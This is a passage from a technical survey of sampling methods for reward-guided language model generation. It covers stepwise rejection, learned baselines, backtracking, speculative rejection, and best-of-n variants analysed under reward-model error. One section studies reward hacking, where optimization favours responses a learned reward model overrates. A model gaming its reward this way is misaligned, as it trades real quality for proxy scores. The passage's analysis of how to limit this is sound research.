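Suppose a response has ten independent blocks of text, each block meets a requirement half the time, and the target allows only responses in which every block meets it. Each block's density ratio is at most 2, so the bound for the whole response is 2^10. Rejecting whole responses therefore takes 1,024 complete responses on average, or 10,240 blocks. A blockwise sampler redraws each block until it passes, which takes an average of two draws per block, or 20 block draws in total, as much text as two complete responses.

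Most of this saving comes from keeping the accepted blocks. A sampler that abandoned each response at its first rejected block and restarted from the beginning would still generate 2,046 blocks on average.

### The weight each step needs

In this example a sampler can judge each block without knowing the rest of the response. Usually, though, the merit of an opening depends on what the reference policy tends to write after it. For a partial response s, let

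V(s) = average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over reference-policy responses y that begin with s

The soft value of s is the logarithm of V(s). V equals the normalizer Z for an empty response and exp(r/β) for a complete one.

The target gives all responses that begin with s a combined probability of π_ref(s|x)·V(s)/Z. If s′ is s followed by one more block, dividing this expression for s′ by the one for s gives

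π_β(s′|s) = π_ref(s′|s) · V(s′)/V(s)

The density ratio of a single step is therefore V(s′)/V(s). Exact stepwise rejection draws the next block from the reference policy and accepts it with probability V(s′)/V_max, where V_max is the largest V any next block could give. Otherwise it redraws the block. Each step takes V_max/V(s) draws on average. Multiplying the step ratios over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(r/β)/Z, so the output follows the target exactly.

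No other weight works in general. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a proof with opening A or B. Opening A always leads to a reward of 1, while B leads to a reward of 3 one time in ten and to 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, V is e² ≈ 7.4 for A and 0.1·e⁶ + 0.9 ≈ 41.2 for B, so B has probability 85% under the target. If a sampler instead weighted each opening by exp(average reward/β), with average rewards of 1 for A and 0.3 for B, it would choose B 20% of the time.

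A reward model trained on complete responses may not predict either quantity from an opening. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) weights each new block by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for the text so far. This matches the tilted target if the reward is a sum over blocks and earlier blocks don't affect later ones. Otherwise, it defines a different distribution.

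That distribution can still produce good answers. In practice, Quamar and colleagues keep the highest-scoring candidate for each block and try more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. With the same compute, their method had a higher win rate against the unmodified model than best-of-30 did in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task, the exception being Pythia-6.9B on school mathematics.

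The true soft values are also typically intractable to compute, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, so developers train a network to predict them from sampled completions. Those samples can again miss the tail. In the proof example, one completion in ten accounts for 98% of V for opening B, and a sample of ten completions contains no such completion 35% of the time.

### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

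Madhow and colleagues turn stepwise rejection into a practical method called Learnable Chernoff Baselines, which works for autoregressive language models and diffusion models. The method first trains a network to estimate the soft values.

The simplest version of this method tests every step against one fixed ceiling and can take up to exp(R/β) draws per step for a reward range R. In the ten-block example, the best possible V is 1, but after a good first block V is only 1/512, because nine blocks still have to pass. The fixed ceiling therefore makes the sampler reject a good first block 511 times out of 512. In total, it needs 2,046 block draws on average, the same as starting again after every failure.

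The remedy is a ceiling that depends on the current state, which Madhow and colleagues call a baseline. With v for the estimated soft value and B(s) for the baseline, the acceptance probability is

min(1, exp(v(s′) − B(s)))

The sampler clips any proposal whose value exceeds the baseline. The user sets a parameter δ, and the baseline must be high enough that at most a fraction δ of proposals exceed it, averaged over the states the sampler visits. A smaller δ raises the baseline, which makes the output more accurate but requires more draws.

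The baseline is the sum of a learned prediction b(s) and a safety margin τ. The margin comes from the Chernoff bound, which limits the chance of a large deviation by means of an average exponential:

τ = (1/λ) · ( log(1/δ) + log E[ exp(λ·(v(s′) − b(s))) ] )

Training sets b and λ to minimize a quantity J that penalizes predictions that are too low, which would clip good proposals, or too high, which would waste draws.

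#### What the guarantee covers

Apart from a term for errors in learning the baseline, Madhow and colleagues prove that

TV(output, estimated target) ≤ ( 2δ/(1 − c)² ) · Σ_t exp(J_t)

The sum runs over generation steps, and c is the highest probability, over all states, that a proposal reaches the baseline. J_t is never negative, so each step adds at least 2δ to the limit. With 32 steps, δ would have to be below about 0.0016 to guarantee an error under 0.1. The main experiments use δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, where the guarantee is too weak to be informative about accuracy.

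The "estimated target" is the distribution that the learned soft values define. A separate theorem bounds its distance from the true tilted target, but the bound is the error in the soft values multiplied by ½·exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 11,000.

#### The two-dimensional task

In the first experiment, a diffusion model generates points in a plane. About 95% of the points cluster around (5, 0) and the rest around (−5, 0). A point earns a reward of 1 if its first coordinate is below −7, and about one point in 900 earns the reward. Compute is measured in units of one ordinary generation.

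At β = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the learned baseline used 5.5 units per sample, and stepwise rejection with the fixed ceiling used 69, or 12.5 times as many. Best-of-n needed n = 40 to produce a similar-looking plot, which used about seven times as many units as the learned baseline.

These ratios compare methods that all fall short of the true target, which puts about 14% of its probability on rewarded points. Madhow and colleagues report that best-of-45 put as many points in the rewarded region as their sampler did, which works out to about 5%. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the estimated values. When they ran the sampler three times and kept the best point, the output came close to the target. This took 10 units, still far fewer than the roughly 127 that exact rejection sampling of finished points would take.

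#### LLaDA

The second experiment uses the three-sentence stories from LLaDA-8B, in which the sentences should begin with A, B and C. The learned baseline used δ = 0.5. The last row is an original calculation from the reward statistics, not an experimental result.

| Method | Stories with all three letters right | Cost, in ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 74.6% | 2.00 |
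| Learned baseline, β = 0.3 | 74.2% | 1.21 |
| Learned baseline, β = 0.1 | 81.8% | 1.59 |
| Stepwise rejection, fixed ceiling, β = 0.1 | 83.2% | 12.60 |
| Exact rejection of whole stories, β = 0.1 | about 98% | about 1.9 |

The learned baseline needs 20% to 40% fewer model queries than best-of-2 for similar results. But whole-story rejection would need only slightly more queries and return a correct story nearly every time. Stepwise rejection can gain little when half of all responses already earn the full reward, and here errors in its soft values eliminated much of the possible gain.

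Training the value network and the baseline used about 7,500 generated stories. At β = 0.1, the sampler saves 0.41 of a story per answer compared with best-of-2, so it has to answer the same prompt about 18,000 times to save as many stories as training used.

A third experiment used a learned reward model and prompts that the networks had not seen in training. At β = 0.45, the sampler raised the reward by 0.50 standard deviations using the equivalent of 1.75 full draws, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 using 2. The researchers trained the network to predict average reward instead of the soft value, so even a perfect network would have given the sampler a different target distribution.

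### How errors compound

Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in the estimated values can make the distribution of long responses very different from the target. In their example, the reference policy generates the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target allows only strings without c. Suppose the estimated V is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a (the paper allows any percentage) and correct otherwise. The stepwise sampler then generates a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5 at every position. The total variation distance from the target is only 0.024 for one letter, but about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

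Every estimate in this example is within 10% of the true value, but the estimates are inconsistent with each other. The true V(s) equals the average of V(s′) over the possible next blocks, which is why the intermediate values cancel. Here the estimate of V(s) differs from the average of the estimates of V(s′) by about 5% at every step, so the errors accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the errors do not grow with length if the estimates are consistent, as when a network represents them implicitly through a policy.

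Zhu and Lu call this mismatch the Bellman error. They prove that if it is at most ε at each step, the stepwise sampler's total variation error after T steps is at most 2Tε, so the guarantee only helps when ε is below 1/(2T). More computation cannot always make up for a larger ε, because in the worst case, they also prove, the running time of any sampler that uses such estimates grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, that is about 4 × 10^27.

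Delayed value estimates do even more damage. In the earlier model of 100 random bits, each 1 earns a point and the target averages 73 ones. If the estimated value of each partial response ignores its last bit, every estimate is still within a factor of two of the truth, but each bit affects the estimates only one step after it has been chosen. The estimate is therefore the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so the stepwise sampler returns unmodified samples from the reference policy, with 50 ones on average.

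### Backtracking

A sampler that can delete text can use late information. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which adapts a 1989 algorithm by Sinclair and Jerrum. It moves at random among partial responses, adding or deleting one token at a time. From a partial response s, it chooses between these moves:

- add a token to reach s′, with weight π_ref(s′|s)·V(s′)
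- delete the last token, with weight V(s)

At each step the walk also has a 50% chance of staying where it is, which the convergence proof requires. In the delayed example, if the walk moves, it has a 65% chance of deleting a 0 it has just written, but only a 41% chance of deleting a 1.

The proof that this works treats the responses as a tree, with a link between each partial response and every one-token extension of it. The link between s and its extension s′ has weight π_ref(s′|x)·V(s′). The two rules above amount to choosing among the links at s in proportion to their weights, and a random walk of this kind visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, with weight π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β), so complete responses appear in exactly the target proportions even if the estimates for partial ones are wrong.

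This argument needs the exact reward for complete responses. Errors in the estimates for partial responses affect only how long the walk takes to converge. If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth, each run takes on the order of H² moves for a response of H tokens. Only about one run in H ends on a complete response, so the total is on the order of H³ moves. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a simple change reduces this to H². This result is consistent with Zhu and Lu's exponential lower bound, because small mismatches at each step can add up to estimates that are wrong by an enormous factor, and the fixed-factor assumption for VGB rules out such estimates.

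Even with H² scaling, backtracking takes on the order of 10,000 moves for a 100-token response, while stepwise rejection needs about 200 draws if no step's bound is above 2. Backtracking makes sense when the value estimates are too inconsistent for stepwise rejection and whole-response rejection would take exponentially many draws.

The reported gains on language models are modest. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B write Python test cases and compared the distribution of their lengths with the target. The error was 70 with backtracking and 92 with stepwise rejection, with standard errors of 8 and 7. The mix of data types was slightly less accurate with backtracking, but the difference was within the margin of error. To save time, they stopped each walk at its first complete response, which they acknowledge can bias the output.

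Later work extends the idea to other generators. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), backtracking means masking tokens again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the idea to continuous data by repeatedly noising and denoising a sample. It proves that an imperfect estimate changes the speed of convergence but not the target.

#### Parallel alternatives

Backtracking is slow partly because each move depends on the last. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyze sequential Monte Carlo, which extends N partial responses in parallel and, after each step, copies or drops them at random according to how much V has changed. Their limit on the total variation error is

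H · √( C·(1 + χ²)/N )

where C is the largest density ratio of a single step and χ² measures the error in the values. With 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect values, an error of 0.1 would take two million parallel responses by this formula, although one stepwise sampler would then be exact. The formula is pessimistic, but they prove that even with perfect values the method needs a number of parallel responses that grows at least like √H. Adding a rejection test to each step removes this requirement.

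The method did well on mathematics with far fewer responses. Using a small Qwen model and a separate model that scores reasoning steps, it was at least as accurate with N = 32 as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in the MATH500 benchmark. But when Golowich and colleagues varied the sharpness of the scores on ten of these problems, value estimates with larger errors often led to higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong attempts but also some kinds of correct solution. That loss hardly matters for finding one correct answer, though it does matter for sampling from the target.

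### Speculative rejection

Best-of-n can also save computation by stopping weak candidates early. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe one way to do this in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. A response takes up more GPU memory as it gets longer, so their program starts far more responses than the GPU has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model, drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, and continues with the rest. It repeats this as needed and returns the finished response with the highest reward.

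The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, dropping every response that scored lower than the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens. That threshold is known only in hindsight, so the program drops a fixed fraction instead.

With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with n between 1,920 and 3,840. Some of this advantage may come from better software, because Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library function and their own method on a custom inference system. The savings were smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the model, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to reject.

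GPT-4-Turbo also compared both methods with best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of these comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. For Mistral-7B, best-of-3,840 won more often than speculative rejection, 76% compared with 69%.

Speculative rejection has no random acceptance test and is not designed to sample from the tilted target. It can also discard the best responses. In the proof example, if the reward model scored opening A above opening B, the program could drop every response that starts with B, even though only those can earn a reward of 3. Sun and colleagues point out that reward models are normally trained on complete responses and that the link between early and final scores probably varies by prompt. They suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score instead. That would help best-of-n, but exact sampling would still need soft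 values.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies early rejection within single reasoning steps. The method generates the first 32 to 128 tokens of a step for each candidate, scores them with a model trained to judge reasoning steps, and completes only the best. On mathematics problems, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with similar accuracy. The correlation between partial and full scores for a step was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64.

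They also prove a limit on the chance of dropping the best of N candidates:

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any other candidate's, and σ is the size of the noise. With 64 candidates, the formula gives a probability below one only if Δ is more than four times σ. The two best candidates will often be closer than that, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. The experiments measure whether the final answer is correct, and a program can drop the best candidate without losing accuracy if it keeps another correct one.

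## Exact sampling and best-of-n when the reward model is wrong

An exact sampler reproduces its target distribution, but that distribution depends on scores from a learned reward model, and some of those scores are wrong. Optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. With enough optimization, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the output falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

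In the five-response example, suppose that response E is fluent nonsense instead of a brilliant answer. The reward model still gives it 8, but its true reward is 0. The other four scores are correct.

| Method | Mean draws | E's share of the output | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exact, β = 1 | 800 | 8% | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Exact, β = 0.5 | 9,662 | 97% | 7.82 | 0.09 |
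| Clipped at a reward of 3, β = 0.5 | 13 | 0.13% | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 3.04 | 2.96 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 7.7% | 3.38 | 2.77 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 6.16 | 1.10 |

Sampling exactly makes the results worse here. At β = 0.5, the exact sampler takes almost 10,000 draws per answer and returns nonsense 97% of the time, while a sampler whose reward limit is too low for exact sampling does well with 13 draws. The exact sampler's true reward never exceeds about 1.62 at any β. Best-of-n reaches 2.96 near n = 100 before it also declines.

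Clipping and a moderate n both help because they limit how much more often a response can appear than it does under the reference policy. If E were a correct proof, the same limit would keep the best answer from appearing more often. The scores are the same in both cases, so a sampler cannot distinguish the cases using scores alone.

### How reward errors become regret

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyzes this problem in what it calls the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a single prompt, an algorithm can draw responses from the reference policy and see each one's log-probability and score. The number of draws measures its cost. Both the score r and the true reward r_true lie between 0 and R_max, but the algorithm never sees r_true. The quality of the reward model is its mean squared error over the reference policy:

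ε² = E_ref[ (r − r_true)² ]

In the example, only E has the wrong score, so ε² is 0.0001 × 8² = 0.0064 and ε is 0.08. The average error can therefore be small even when the error on a rare response is very large.

The framework measures success by regret, which is how far the output's mean true reward falls below that of a comparator, a policy the developer would like to match. The difficulty of matching the comparator depends on coverage, or how often the reference policy produces the comparator's responses. Average coverage, C, is the comparator's density ratio to the reference policy, averaged over the comparator's own responses, which equals χ² + 1. Uniform coverage, C_max, is the largest such ratio. Lower values of either mean better coverage. For the five-response target at β = 1, C is 66 and C_max is 800.

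Coverage matters because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a policy π with density ratio w and average coverage C_π,

E_π[ |r − r_true| ] = E_ref[ w · |r − r_true| ] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] · ε² ) = √( C_π · ε² )

Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely, so its C_π is at most n, and the reward model overrates best-of-n's output by at most √(n·ε²) on average. In the example, this limit is 0.8 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 10,000, while the actual average overestimates are 0.08 and 5.1.

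#### The regret of best-of-n

Apart from constant factors, the regret of best-of-n is at most

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / n + √( n · ε² )

The first term falls with n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. The second term is the regret from reward hacking, and it grows with n. With the best choice of n, the total regret is proportional to ε^(2/3).

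The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below ¼·√(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and both R_max and C are close to 1, the two rates differ by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For every n, there is a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3) or more, so the slower rate is not just a weakness of the proof. But the problem can depend on n. The theorem therefore shows that no rule that sets n from ε and C alone can guarantee a faster rate, and leaves open whether a developer could do better by tuning n on each problem separately.

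Best-of-n does much better when uniform coverage is also good. The first term then becomes R_max·exp(−n/C_max), which shrinks exponentially in n, so a moderate n suffices and the tuned regret is about √(C_max·ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. If rewards are pass-or-fail and the comparator is the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer, every correct answer has the same density ratio, so C_max equals C and tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

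### InferenceTimePessimism

The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for a policy whose true reward is high even if the reward model errs in the most damaging way. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit gives a guaranteed minimum. Since √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2, for any positive β,

E_π[r_true] ≥ E_π[r] − (β/2)·C_π − ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the score minus (β/2)·C_π gives the best guarantee. The subtracted term is a χ² penalty for diverging from the reference policy. In this method β sets the weight of that penalty, so its values are not comparable with KL temperatures.

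A χ² penalty penalizes making rare responses more likely much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Raising E from 0.01% to 8% of the output adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, but about 32 to C_π/2, which depends on the ratio's square. The paper cites an earlier proof that the KL-regularized policy can miss the best possible guarantee at every β.

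#### The algorithm

To find the optimal density ratio w, set the derivative of w·r − (β/2)·w² equal to a constant λ. This gives w = (r − λ)/β, or zero for any response scoring below λ. The constant must make w average to one over the reference policy. The algorithm estimates it and then samples by rejection:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages to one over this batch. The program sorts the scores and first tries the mean score minus β. If some responses score below that value, it removes the lowest scorers from the sum and solves again until the answer is consistent.
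3. Draw up to n more responses. Accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R_max − λ), and return the first one accepted.
4. If the test rejects them all, return one extra draw untested.

In the four-response example without E, take β = 0.25 and assume that the batch matches the true probabilities. The mean score minus β is 0.5, which is above A's score of 0, so A drops out. Solving again without A gives λ = 1, so B gets no weight either. The density ratio is (2 − 1)/0.25 = 4 for C and 8 for D. The output is C 60% of the time and D 40%, and the acceptance test takes 8 draws on average.

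Adding E raises this to 28 draws, whereas for the exponential tilt at its β of 1, adding E raises the number from 5.9 to 800. E makes up only 0.28% of the output. At β = 0.05, the method reaches a mean true reward of 2.96, the same as best-of-100, with about 120 draws plus the batch used to estimate λ.

#### Why linear weights are cheap

The value of λ is never below the mean score minus β, and scores are never negative, so the largest density ratio is

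(R_max − λ)/β ≤ R_max/β + 1

Under the exponential tilt, the largest ratio can approach exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, while the other limit is 11. The exponential is the worst case for the KL-regularized policy, although the paper presents it as a minimum.

#### The guarantee

With n of at least about R_max/β, up to a logarithm, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

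√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is what the policy loses by staying close to the reference, and the third is what it can still lose to reward errors. Setting β = ε/√C balances them and gives the optimal regret, √(C·ε²). Sampling with this β takes about R_max·√C/ε draws. Any algorithm that achieves the optimal regret must have this dependence on 1/ε.

For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for any n, so extra computation can't push the policy's quality below the guaranteed level. Quality can still decline as n grows if it starts above that level. A developer must also choose β, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

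#### Experiments

The researchers tested both methods on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single response from Mistral-7B, for each of four reward models of increasing size. Best-of-n uses a fixed n of 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism uses the best β found.

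| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 does worse than no selection. Pessimism avoids this loss, but it gives up some of the benefit of selection with the strongest reward model. The gap of over ten points on GSM8K is far larger than the standard errors of about two points. On one GSM8K prompt that the researchers examined, no incorrect answer scored as high under ArmoRM as the best correct ones, so best-of-n could not gain reward by choosing an incorrect answer over them.

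This comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but not n. With a large enough β, the pessimistic method returns almost unmodified reference samples, so with the best β it should rarely do much worse than the reference policy. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the pass-or-fail rewards, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal. A test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

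Tuning either method this way requires the correct answers. RSO's tests of β can't replace this tuning, because RSO scored the output with the same reward model that had selected the training data.

### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, later reached a more favorable verdict on best-of-n with Ved Sriraman. Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. They measure success by win rate against the reference policy, and reward error by pairwise disagreement:

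ε_pair = average disagreement between r and r_true about which of two reference draws is better

A reversed verdict counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. For coverage they use the minimum sampling error from the earlier analysis of a fixed number of draws, here with π* as the comparator:

S(M) = Σ_y max(0, π*(y|x) − M · π_ref(y|x))

Apart from constants, they prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most

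n · ε_pair · log(1/ε_pair) + S( n / log(1/ε_pair) )

The first term again measures reward hacking, because best-of-n can magnify the average disagreement up to n times. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the minimum of M·ε_pair + S(M) over M, so tuned best-of-n has the best possible regret, up to a logarithm. The hard cases for squared error involve rare responses with very high true rewards, which barely affect a win rate.

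Neither theorem gives a safe n in practice. Even if a reward model ranked 95% of pairs correctly, n·ε_pair would reach 1 at n = 20, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The bounds show how the possible loss grows with n, but a typical reward model may do much better than they suggest because its mistakes need not be concentrated among its highest scores.

#### Choosing at random among the top scorers

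Best-of-n still declines when n is too large. Sriraman and Block prevent this with a small change:

1. Choose a selection strength M, then draw n responses and score them.
2. Keep the n/M highest scorers, rounded up, breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of them at random.

With M = 20 and n = 1,000, the program picks at random from the top 50. When n is no larger than M, it keeps one response and is ordinary best-of-n. As n grows, the output approaches the reference policy restricted to its top 1/M of scores, and no response ever becomes more than M times as likely. A larger n makes the cut-off more accurate without making the selection stricter. The regret is at most a constant times

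S(M) + M·ε_pair + 1/n

In the running example with M = 20 and a very large n, the output is D 99.8% of the time and E 0.2% of the time, giving an average true reward of 2.99. The example favors this rule because the top 5% of responses are almost all D. If the cut-off were known, the threshold method described earlier would give the same distribution in 20 draws on average. M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common where a decline at large n is not a concern.

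When the opponent is a different model, such as GPT-4 in some public benchmarks, the reward-error term grows by a factor of L, the largest density ratio of the opponent to the reference policy. L could be very large for a much stronger opponent.

#### Where the χ² method fails

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than that of their variant, even at its best β. One choice of numbers for their construction is:

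| Response | Reference policy | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 3.99% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |

The χ² weights are proportional to the score minus λ, so if ordinary responses get no weight, the flawed response has a density ratio at least ten times that of a good one. At the best β, the flawed response makes up 2.4% of the output and the win rate is 95.6%. Choosing at random from the top 4% returns the flawed response 0.25% of the time and has a win rate of 97.8%, close to the maximum of 98.0%. Converting the scores to quantiles before applying the χ² method would nearly close this gap, because the good and flawed responses would then have similar scores.

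#### Why both results hold

This example does not contradict the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism. The reward model misorders only about 0.02% of pairs, which is excellent by Sriraman and Block's measure, but its root-mean-square error is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an error that large, the guarantee for expected reward is too weak to rule anything out.

Conversely, Sriraman and Block prove that a tiny pairwise error does not limit the loss of expected reward if true rewards are unbounded, because the few misjudged pairs may be the ones whose true rewards differ most. The two analyses agree on pass-or-fail rewards, where win rate and expected reward are equivalent.

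The choice between them therefore depends on whether it matters how bad a failure is. Win rate suits a writing assistant whose users only compare answers. It is a poor measure for medical advice, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one count as equal losses.

### Smoothing the choice

Soft best-of-n offers another way to weaken selection. Aminian and colleagues analyze it with rewards converted to quantiles. Their measure of reward error depends on the temperature:

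ε_β = β · log E_ref[ exp( (r_true − r)²/β ) ]

For large β this is close to the mean squared error, and as β shrinks it approaches the largest squared error on any response. Let C_r be one divided by the reference probability of the top-scoring responses, and C_true the same for the truly best ones. The regret of soft best-of-n compared with always returning a best response is at most

√ε_β · (√C_r + √C_true) + √( 2·log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n) ) + β·log C_true

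For best-of-n, the last term disappears, but the largest error replaces ε_β. Smoothing can therefore give a better limit when a few responses have much larger errors than the rest, while best-of-n has the better limit when the reward model is perfect.

Unlike the √(n·ε²) term, these limits don't grow with n, but they are rarely informative. If rewards are spread evenly, as the analysis assumes, the very top responses are rare and C_r is large. In the running example C_r is 10,000, so even a maximum error of 0.01 would make the first term at least 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

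Their experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model judged true quality. With a strong reward model, harmlessness improved substantially as n grew. With a weak reward model, harmlessness under best-of-n fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the drop. But the plotted scores for the weak reward model all lie within about 0.04 of each other, so smoothing prevented only a small loss and did not make the reward model useful.

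Smoothing also gives little protection when n is very large and β is small, because the output then approaches the tilted target.

### Adding evidence from other models

Wang and colleagues try to improve the evidence as well as the selection rule. Their variant of soft best-of-n, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), gives each model's log-probabilities or scores a separate weight. With only the reference policy and one reward model, the target is proportional to

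π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(r(x, y)/β)

An α above one favors responses that are likely under the reference policy. In the running example at β = 0.5, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts E's share from 97% to 2.7% and raises the mean true reward from 0.09 to 1.90. But unlikely responses aren't always bad. Every long response has a tiny probability, so a large α may favor short or conventional answers.

Wang and colleagues set the weights by collecting a small set of prompts, drawing several candidates for each, and obtaining the true reward of every candidate. They then adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximize the average true reward of the selected responses, with an optional penalty on large weights. A weight can become negative if its reward model tends to score worse answers higher. Wang and colleagues report that, in experiments on visual question answering and mathematics, this calibration made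 selection more robust to reward errors while preserving performance.

Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate this effect for yes-or-no questions, assuming each model's evidence for the correct answer is normally distributed. If one model is right 84% of the time, ten equally good models with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time when combined. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are right only 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 92%. Reward models trained on the same preference data may well share many errors.

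### What β protects against

The KL temperature β limits the effect of reward errors that are small everywhere. If every score is within Δ of the true reward, the tilted target gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(2Δ/β) of what it would have under the true reward. One factor of exp(Δ/β) comes from the response's own weight and the other from the normalizing constant Z. For Δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1, and about 500 million at β = 0.01.

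A rare response with reference probability p, overrated by a large Δ, starts to dominate the output when β falls to around Δ/log(1/p), because p·exp(Δ/β) is then no longer small. For E, this threshold is 0.87. Keeping β above it controls E but also weakens the preference for D over A, whose scores differ by only 3, so no temperature makes the exact sampler perform well in this example. Limiting the density ratio directly, through clipping, a moderate n or a χ² penalty, suppresses E while still selecting strongly among common responses.

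Limiting distance from the reference policy helps little when the reward model overrates common responses. Suppose the reward model scores response B at 3.5 instead of 1. B makes up 30% of reference draws, so best-of-4 returns it 76% of the time, and the mean true reward falls from 1.71 to 1.18. Even a policy that always returned B would have a density ratio of only 3.3. Consistently overrating long or confident answers is an error of this kind, and the remedy is a better reward model.

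None of these methods can distinguish a breakthrough from a mistake by score alone when a rare response scores highly. A cautious sampler suppresses both, while an exact sampler at a low temperature promotes both. A proof checker can settle the question for a proof, but an essay may need a human reader.
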